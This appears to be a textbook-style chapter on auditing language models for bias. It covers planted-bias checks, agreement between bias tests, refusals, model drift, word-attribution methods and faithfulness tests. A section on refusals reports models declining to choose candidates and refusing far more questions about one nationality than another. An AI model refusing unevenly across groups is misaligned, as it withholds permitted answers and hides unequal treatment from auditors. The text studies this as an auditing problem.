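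A more demanding check is to plant a known bias in a model and see whether the test detects it. *BiasGym* (2025) does the planting by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary and training only that token on 500 short paragraphs expressing a stereotype. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) varies the amount of bias. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on harmless text and another on harmful text, blends the two copies in five proportions, and compares an internal measure of bias with the blends' behaviour.

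The firm's auditor could fine-tune three copies of the screener to reject 2%, 5% and 20%, respectively, of acceptable applicants who mention a women's club. A test that cannot tell the 20% copy from the original is useless for this audit. A test that can may still miss biases learned in ordinary training, which are usually subtler and less uniform than planted ones.

### Comparing the verdicts of different tests

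If several tests measure the same bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Suppose three tests rank four candidate models for the screener, where 1 is the least biased.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BBQ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Reference letters | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

*Kendall's W* measures the agreement among the rankings. With *m* tests and *n* models, and *S* as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total,

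*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

The average total is 7.5, so *S* = 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5 and *W* = 60/540 = 0.11. Identical rankings would give *W* = 1. Random rankings give 1/*m* on average, which is 0.33 here, so these three tests show no sign of agreement.

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found that three common methods ranked the same five models differently. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second when a language model judged its answers, and third when a program compared the sentiment of its answers about different nationalities. They suspect that the model's caution explains the difference. In one BBQ question, a speaker complains that a British friend was rude to the guests at an event. Asked who the rude guest was, Llama answered "not answerable", which BBQ counted as wrong.

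But Berrayana and colleagues used BBQ's accuracy as their measure of bias. Accuracy counts an "unknown" answer as wrong when the text settles the question, while BBQ's own bias score ignores it, so their choice of scoring may have caused part of the conflict. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models tested.

### Ten tests on ten models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They rebuilt ten tests of workplace gender bias and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests had 12 to 40 items each, 268 in total. Every model answered each item three times at the least random setting, for 8,040 requests.

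BBQ and BiasAsker, which asks models to compare groups, had reached *saturation*, meaning that nearly all the models gave the same safe answer, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Every model's BBQ score was within 0.01 of zero. Saturation depends on the models as well as the test, since BBQ distinguished between models somewhat better after Guey and colleagues added weaker ones. Questions about age in the BBQ format also still distinguished between the original ten models.

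Guey and colleagues converted the results of the other eight tests to a common scale, on which positive scores meant favouring men or following a stereotype and negative scores meant favouring women.

| Test | What the model does | Average size of score | Average score with sign | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imaginary person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
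| OpinionQA | Rates opinions about the workplace | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| Reference Letters | Writes recommendations | 0.14 | −0.04 | Below 0 |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | Below 0 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions | 0.04 | 0.00 | Below 0 |

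The tests did not agree on which models were most biased. *W* was 0.07, and random rankings would agree at least as well 83% of the time (*p* = 0.83). Guey and colleagues suggest that the models might be too similar to rank, or that the tests might measure different things.

To decide between these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. But agreement among the six tests they could compare stayed low, with *W* at 0.13 across all sixteen models and 0.11 across the six added models alone. They therefore favour the view that the tests measure different things.

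The direction of the bias also varied with the task. Models tended to follow stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, but favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. A similar test of social class found an even stronger preference, with models picking the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions. Those decisions include three repeats of each question, so they provide much less evidence than 278 independent decisions would.

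### Weaknesses in the ten-test comparison

Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight tests detected bias, because the confidence intervals for the models' average absolute scores were above zero. This is weak evidence, since an average of absolute scores can never be negative. Suppose four unbiased models score +0.05, −0.04, +0.03 and −0.04 by chance. Their average score is zero, but their average absolute score is 0.04. Any interval made by resampling those four absolute scores will also lie above zero, since the smallest is 0.03.

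Discrim-Eval seems to be a real example, with an average size of 0.04 and an average score of 0.00. When Guey and colleagues resampled the test items, the average kept its sign in only 51% of resamples for Discrim-Eval and 52% for Reference Letters. The evidence is much better for the first five tests in the table, whose averages kept their sign in at least 95% of resamples. All ten models had positive scores on Marked Personas and OpinionQA and negative scores on BiasLab.

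The ranking result has a different problem, which is that noise lowers the correlation between two tests even when they measure the same thing. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.56 for Hiring and WinoBias but only 0.21 for BiasLab and Marked Personas. If negative reliabilities count as zero, this maximum averages about 0.10 over all pairs of the eight tests, which corresponds to a *W* of about 0.21. With the nine models that had scores on every test, *W* had to exceed 0.23 to be significant. The calculation is rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain, but it suggests that the comparison would probably have found no significant agreement even if all eight tests had measured the same bias.

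Adding weaker models doesn't fully solve this. Of the six tests in that comparison, only Marked Personas became fairly reliable, and two still had negative reliabilities. Guey and colleagues did not run Hiring or WinoBias, their two most reliable tests, on the weaker models.

The opposite directions are better evidence that the tests measure different behaviour, because random noise would not consistently raise scores on one test and lower them on another. However, a positive score on the common scale can mean two different things. A model that describes nurses as women and also prefers a woman for a nursing job could score positive for the description and negative for the preference, although both fit the stereotype. The pattern also did not hold for age, where the hiring test showed a preference for younger candidates, in line with the stereotype.

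Age was also the only topic on which the rankings agreed more than expected by chance (*W* = 0.32, *p* = 0.012). That result came from seven models and was no longer statistically significant when Guey and colleagues left out nearly saturated tests.

Finally, the study used rebuilt versions of the tests, and nobody has yet checked their scores against those of the originals. Two of the rebuilt tests use word lists instead of trained classifiers. Guey and colleagues had also designed BiasLab and wrote the Hiring test for this study. They estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 items for Hiring, 248 for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab. Despite these objections, their practical advice is still sound, and the accounting firm should not choose a model because it came first on one short test. It is still unclear why the rankings disagree.

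### Counting refusals

Claude Sonnet 4 had no score on the gender version of the Hiring test because it refused to choose a candidate based on names. Guey and colleagues suggest that refusing may have been the right response. Counting a refusal as an unbiased answer would reward a model for not responding, while leaving it out removes the model from the ranking. They recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome.

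Leaving refusals out can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a chatbot version of the accounting screener receives 100 applications from each of two groups. It declines to assess 10 from group A and 30 from group B, then selects half of the rest from each group. Among the applications it assessed, both selection rates are 50%. Among all applications, they are 45% and 35%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.78.

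Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three language models questions about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the questions asked for a practical decision, such as whether to give housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The two other models, both small, refused none.

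Kashif and colleagues then gave the refusals to seven scoring tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. None identified the gap in refusals between groups. One word list flagged every refusal, but only because the list included "can" and the software had split "can't" in two. The two judges that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones rated most refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look less unequal. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because a judge that reads one answer at a time cannot detect which group gets more refusals.

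Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers, with a third category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. Auditors also have to check how their software recognises a refusal. An early version of the filter missed curly apostrophes, an error that would have reduced the second gap from 1.76 times to 1.15 times.

### Results that go out of date

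Even a sound audit describes a model only as it was on the date of testing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests to models from five providers. The models read pitches from start-ups and decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university.

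After a year, only one of the four original models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Identical prompts now produced a significantly different pattern across nine effects of gender, origin and university (*p* = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite-university advantage was 0.38 and no effect had changed detectably.

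The evidence that the pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular change. Each run had 5,400 requests but only 36 founder names, and requests with the same name are not independent. When Facchini allowed for this and corrected for testing nine effects, no single change remained significant. The records of the 2025 run also don't show which model the provider served, so the only evidence of which model it was is the code that made the requests. Facchini cannot tell whether the provider changed the model or only how it ran the model.

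Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clearer change in a single effect. Its elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks and remained significant after correction. But the test was repeated only once for each model, so it is hard to know how much such results normally vary from run to run.

The advantage for founders from elite universities lasted better than some other findings, appearing in all 16 runs of the main pitch, including those with replacement models. But when DeepSeek's model was replaced, the gap in how often it funded elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts it gave to funded founders shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought that the bias had mostly gone. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, whereas New York City accepts a bias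 audit that is up to a year old.

### A checklist for judging an audit

Vladimirova and colleagues propose reporting fairness results with a "Fairness Card" that lists the prompts, settings, scoring method, model version and how refusals were handled. Readers can look for the same details in any audit.

1. Does the test resemble the intended use? For the accounting screener, that means accounting résumés and the firm's own instructions. A high score on a word-association test is a reason to investigate further, and a low one is no reason to stop.
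2. How many different items did the auditor use, and how reliable were the scores? Repeated runs of the same items don't count as new ones.
3. Does the result hold when the auditor rewords the instructions or changes the order of the candidates?
4. What is the smallest planted bias that the test can detect?
5. Could the statistic have come out at zero or in the opposite direction? If not, a positive value means little without an estimate of what chance would produce.
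6. Has the test reached saturation? If every model gets the same near-perfect score, a harder or less direct test may still find differences.
7. Who or what scored the answers, and did anyone check the scorer for bias?
8. How often did the model refuse for each group, and does the main result include those cases?
9. If the audit ranks models, do other reliable tests give a similar order, and are the gaps larger than the noise?
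10. Which version of the model did the auditor test, when and with what settings? The firm should repeat the audit whenever the provider changes the model, and at regular intervals in case a change goes unannounced.

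## Scoring how much each input word contributed to a prediction

Once an auditor has found that a model treats groups differently, *word attribution* can suggest which words are responsible. In the additive version of the accounting screener, a detail's score is the number it adds to the sum, such as −0.8 for the women's chess club. A large language model has no such fixed numbers, so each attribution method needs its own definition of a contribution.

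| Method | Question it answers | What it compares the text with | Access | Cost for *n* words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | What changes if this word goes and the rest stay? | The text without the word | Outputs | *n* + 1 runs |
| Gradient | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in this word? | A slightly altered input | Weights | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | How much does this word add if all the words fade in together? | A blank input, usually all zeros | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
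| LIME | Which simple sum best imitates the model near this text? | Copies with random words deleted | Outputs | 5,000 runs by default |
| Shapley values | How much does this word add on average, over every order of adding words? | Texts with every combination of words missing | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs, or fewer with sampling |
| Attention weights | Which tokens did a layer take information from? | Nothing | Internal states | One run |

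A screener with two relevant cues is enough to show how the definitions differ. Suppose it deducts one point if a résumé contains a female name or a women's chess club, and still only one point if it contains both. The deduction is

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂

where *x*₁ is 1 if the name is present and 0 if it is absent, and *x*₂ does the same for the club. Khan's résumé has both cues, so her deduction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With neither cue, it would be 0.

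### Removing one word at a time

*Occlusion* removes a word and runs the model again:

score = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without the word)

If the auditor removes Khan's name, the club still triggers the deduction, so the name scores 1 − 1 = 0. The club also scores 0, for the same reason. Occlusion is in effect a paired-input test whose second version has a gap instead of a substitute.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored each word in film reviews by removing it and dividing the change in the correct label's log-probability by the original log-probability. A negative score meant that the model did better without the word. For example, one model gave the correct label for a positive review a higher probability after they removed "shame", which described the film's subject rather than its quality.

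Dividing by the original log-probability inflates the scores for confident predictions. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 scores only 0.32. The formula printed in the paper gives scores with the opposite sign to those the paper reports.

### Following the gradient

A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes in response to a very slight change in the numbers that represent a word. In the two-cue screener, the gradient for the name is 1 − *x*₂. The club is present, so *x*₂ is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient for the club is also 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the same problem with a small network. Once its two inputs have pushed the output to its limit, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are 0.

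In a real model, a word's embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, each with its own gradient, and the auditor must reduce these gradients to one score. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list the usual methods. If a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4), the mean of the gradient is −0.05. Its *L1 norm*, the sum of the absolute values, is 0.7, and its *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squares, is 0.5. *Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products, giving 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The same word therefore gets a slightly negative score from the mean and a positive score from gradient times input, while the two norms can never be negative.

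Gradient times input estimates how the output would change if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming a constant rate of change along the way. The two-cue screener's output doesn't change at a constant rate, so this method also gives each cue a score of 0.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this problem with *integrated gradients*. The method starts from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input, measuring the gradient on the way:

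score of word *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

Here *x* is the real input, *x′* is the baseline, and *α* goes from 0 to 1. In the two-cue screener, both cues increase together, so the gradient for either cue is 1 − *α* at each point. This gradient averages 0.5 over the path, so each cue scores 0.5. The scores add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, a property called *completeness*.

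Software can measure the gradient at only a limited number of points. With four equally spaced points, the last of them at the real input, the gradients are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Each cue then scores 0.375, and the total is 0.75 instead of 1. With 20 points, the total is 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, and they recommend checking the total and adding points if the error is too large.

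For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. Neither this baseline nor the points between it and a real résumé correspond to text anyone could write, so the scores depend partly on how the model handles inputs it will never receive.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to meet certain reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under different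 sets of requirements. These proofs take the baseline as given, so they cannot help an auditor choose one.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For text, it works as follows.

1. LIME lists the distinct words in the text.
2. It makes thousands of copies, deleting a random selection of words from each. If a chosen word occurs ten times, all ten go.
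3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy the weight exp(−*D*²/2*ν*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *ν*, the *bandwidth*, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. The coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An auditor could notice in the same way that a model penalises a particular college.

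In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) worked out the values that the scores converge to as the number of copies grows. In a long résumé whose other words have no effect, their formulas give each of Khan's two cues a score of about 0.37 at the default bandwidth. A very wide bandwidth would give 0.5, and a very narrow one would give nearly 0, as occlusion does. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, widening the bandwidth changed the score of the word "came" from negative to positive.

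### Averaging over every order

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to text, the method adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that each word makes when it arrives. If Khan's name comes first, it raises the deduction from 0 to 1 and the club then adds nothing. If the club comes first, the name adds nothing. Each cue therefore scores 0.5. The general formula is

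*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other words and |*S*| is the number of words in the set. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word *i*. Thirty words already have more than a billion combinations, so nobody calculates this exactly for a résumé.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed approximations under the name SHAP. One of them, *Kernel SHAP*, fits a linear model to altered copies, much as LIME does, but gives a copy with *s* of the *n* words present the weight

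(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. With these weights and all the combinations, the fit gives exact Shapley values.

The result also depends on how the method handles missing words. Lundberg and Lee define the output for an incomplete text as the model's average output given the words that remain. This average is hard to estimate, so software often treats words as if they occurred independently of one another.

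That assumption can change which words get a nonzero score. Suppose a screener deducts a point for a women's chess club and doesn't use names. Half the applicants have female names, a fifth of those applicants list the club, and nobody else does, so the average deduction is 0.1. Learning that an applicant has a female name raises the expected deduction to 0.2, but it changes nothing if the club is already known. Khan's name scores the average of these two changes, (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05, and the club scores 0.85. If the software assumes independence, the name scores 0 and the club 0.9. An auditor who doesn't know which method the software uses could see the 0.05 and wrongly conclude that the screener uses names.

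### Reading attention weights

Most current language models are *transformers*, whose layers use *attention weights* to decide how much information to take from each token. The weight for token *t* is

*αₜ* = exp(*q* · *kₜ* / √*d*) / Σ exp(*q* · *kᵤ* / √*d*)

where *q* is a list of numbers computed for the token that receives the information, *kₜ* is a list computed for token *t*, *d* is the length of these lists, and the sum covers every token *u*. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer has several sets of them, called *heads*, and an auditor usually takes the average or the maximum over the heads.

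A large attention weight shows that a layer took information from a token, but not how the model used it. In the one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, a token's direct contribution is its attention weight times a value that depends on its content and on the final layer. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of −5 contributes −0.5. Lopardo and colleagues proved that gradients and LIME reflect both factors in this model. Attention weights leave out the value, so they can't distinguish a word that helped an applicant from one that hurt the applicant.

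The formula for the two-cue screener does not determine any attention weights, because two transformers could make the same deductions with quite different ones.

### Why correct methods disagree

Suppose a second screener deducts the point only if both cues are present, so *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. Removing either cue cancels Khan's deduction, so occlusion gives each cue a score of 1. Shapley values give each cue 0.5, because the deduction is credited to whichever cue is added second, and each cue is second in one of the two possible orders.

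| Score of each cue | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, default bandwidth, long résumé | About 0.37 | About 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These results are consistent with each other, and none comes from a coding error. Occlusion measures how much the deduction changes when one cue is removed and the other stays in place. Its scores add up to 0 for the first screener and 2 for the second, so they are not shares of the deduction. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up the deduction, but they give the same scores for both screeners and for a third that deducts half a point for each cue.

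Even integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

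For an audit, the zeros in the table are the most dangerous result, because occlusion misses redundant proxies for the same reason that a paired-input test does when it changes only one detail. Shapley values would reveal the cues, but if five proxies were each enough to trigger the deduction, each would score only 0.2 and might look unimportant. Removing all the suspected cues together shows their full effect of 1 in both screeners. An auditor can also search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, as Li and colleagues did with a second model trained for the purpose.

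### Choices that matter for text

The first choice is how to remove a word. Deleting "women's" from "women's chess club" leaves a natural phrase, but deleting "chess" changes the kind of club. A placeholder token keeps the other words in position, but it has its own embedding. Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score will be close to zero if the placeholder affects the model in the same way as the word. Replacing "women's" with "men's" compares a women's club with a men's club rather than with a club of unstated gender.

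Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In the additive screener, the chess club scores −0.8 when the baseline is a résumé without it. If a tenth of applicants list the club and the baseline is the average applicant, Khan's score for it is −0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.72. Under the same baseline, applicants who don't mention the club get +0.08 for its absence.

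Software must also combine token scores into word scores. If "women" scores −0.5 and "'s" scores +0.2, "women's" scores −0.3 by addition, −0.15 by averaging and −0.5 by taking the score with the largest absolute value. Addition preserves the total for methods that satisfy completeness. A similar choice arises when a text contains several words that refer to a group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech detectors, took the score with the largest absolute value among those words and found that adding or averaging gave similar results.

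Ignoring the sign can be useful when an auditor summarises many résumés. If a name scores +0.4 in half of them and −0.4 in the rest, the average is 0, even though the name affected every prediction. The average absolute score is 0.4, but it doesn't show which applicants the name helped.

Finally, the scores depend on which output the auditor explains. The chess club always subtracts 0.8 from the additive screener's total. For Khan, that lowers the probability of an interview by 0.20. For an applicant whose accounting record is worth 4.0 instead of 1.0, it lowers the probability by only 0.04, because probabilities flatten out near 1. Explaining the total avoids this flattening, but *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that the class scores in an image classifier flattened out even before they were converted to probabilities. With a language model, a sensible choice is to explain the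 log-probability of "interview" minus that of "reject", since a word could make both answers more likely at the expense of all other tokens.

### When the model writes a long answer

When a language model writes a rationale before its decision, the rationale becomes part of the input for that decision. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) finds that the first tokens of a continuation depend strongly on the prompt, while later tokens depend increasingly on the text the model has already generated.

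The scores therefore depend on which tokens can receive them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a small model's answers to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own words got 29% of the attribution and the question got 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such figures that the prompt hardly mattered, which he calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. If the model writes "lacks leadership experience" before rejecting Khan, those words may get most of the attribution for "reject", but something in her résumé may have led the model to write them.

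Alternatively, the auditor can hold the model's text fixed and score only the prompt. For a whole answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, leaving out punctuation and formatting. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead averages the prompt's scores over all the answer's tokens. Both approaches count only the prompt's direct influence on each token.

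Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the indirect influence. Suppose 60% of the rationale's attribution goes to Khan's chess club and 40% to her accounting record. For the word "reject", 80% goes to the rationale and 10% to each of the other two. The club and the record have equal direct influence, but with the indirect influence added, the club's share is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 and the record's is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. For longer chains, if the matrix *A* holds all the direct shares, the total influence is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which also follows influence through intermediate tokens, but only for a limited number of steps.

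Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero so that the shares stay positive and add up to 1. As a result, the auditor cannot tell from the chess club's 0.58 whether every link in the chain pushed towards rejection. The calculation also assumes that influence passes through the rationale proportionally, and it explains only the answer the model wrote. The model might have written a different rationale without the chess club, and the auditor can find out only by running it again with the club removed.

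## Checking whether word scores are faithful and reveal bias

The usual way to test whether word scores are faithful is to delete the highest-scoring words and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven datasets for testing explanations, proposed two measures of this kind:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

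Here *p* is the probability of the model's original answer. If an explanation identifies the words that matter, deleting them should lower *p* a lot, and keeping only them should lower it little or not at all. Comprehensiveness should therefore be high, and sufficiency should be low, despite its name.

### Deletion tests

The additive version of the accounting screener gives Khan a 0.60 probability of rejection. The table shows scores for three explanations of that decision and for an empty explanation.

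| Highlighted detail | Chance of rejection without it | Comprehensiveness | Chance of rejection with nothing else | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's chess club | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Name | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Accounting record | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

Both tests rank the chess club first. They also show that a plausible explanation, that the screener rejected Khan because of her accounting record, is unfaithful, since deleting the record makes rejection more likely.

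Sufficiency is harder to interpret on its own. Because the screener rejects even a blank résumé, highlighting no words gets a seemingly excellent score of −0.02. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored randomly chosen words. On film reviews, random words had a sufficiency of 0.33, compared with 0.09 for the words LIME ranked highest.

LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. Attention weights agreed best with the words that people had highlighted on five of the seven, so the more plausible scores were often less faithful. But LIME had an advantage because it calculates its scores by deleting words, as the test does. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), the words that people highlight may also do badly on deletion tests. The model may not have used the words that people think should decide the answer.

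Different deletion tests can also disagree. One test counts how many of the top words a tester must delete before the decision flips. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the explanations that do best on this test can have the worst sufficiency. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also conflict when cues are redundant. If either a female name or a women's club triggers the deduction, highlighting only the club gives perfect sufficiency, because the club alone triggers the deduction, but zero comprehensiveness, because the name still triggers it after the club is deleted.

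A more basic objection is that deletion makes unnatural text. Deleting "women's chess club" from "captain of the women's chess club" leaves "captain of the", and the model's output may change because the phrase is broken rather than because the information is missing. Models can behave strangely on such fragments. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) cut a question down to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with more confidence than before.

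Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the model on inputs without the highlighted parts, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining produces a different model. A screener trained without club names may learn to rely on colleges instead, and its decisions would then be poor evidence about the original. Replacing the highlighted words with natural alternatives avoids both the unfamiliar gaps and the retraining, and turns the deletion test into a paired-input test.

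### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had long presented attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified. They mainly used LSTMs with one attention layer on top. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in order and carries information from word to word. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diabetes in hospital notes.

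Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with gradient and occlusion scores. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For an LSTM, the average agreement between attention and gradients on the classification tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. They suspect that mixing lowers the agreement, because an LSTM applies its attention weights to internal states that already reflect the surrounding words.

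They also reasoned that different weights should lead to a different prediction. When they shuffled the weights and left the rest of the network alone, the output often barely changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's score stayed at 0.01. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few words identify patients with the disease, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

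Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment and objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, bypassing the trained component that computes them. They had not shown that any one model would produce all those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to match the original predictions while assigning different attention weights.

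This worked, although on most datasets the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had without changing the predictions. On film reviews, the imitation's F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 0.906, and the original's was 0.902. But the imitation's weights were less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple classifier that processed each word without its context. With fixed weights, that classifier scored 0.905 using the original weights, 0.863 using equal weights and 0.700 using the imitation's, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter.

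They also found that attention was sometimes unnecessary. On a news classification task, a model that weighted every word equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 for one with learned weights, so attention can't explain much about how the model does that task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with different attention can make the same predictions, and they warned against treating attention as the one true explanation of a decision. Both papers tested small networks with a single attention layer, so neither shows whether attention explains the decisions of current language models, which have many layers and heads. Lopardo and colleagues cite work suggesting that attention in transformers follows sentence structure, which would make it more useful for describing a model in general than for explaining one decision. The accounting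 firm has reason to run a paired-input test if "women's" gets a large attention weight, but a small weight wouldn't justify skipping the test.

### How often methods disagree

Methods for scoring words also disagree with one another. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared several, including LIME, integrated gradients and attention, and found that they often ranked words differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

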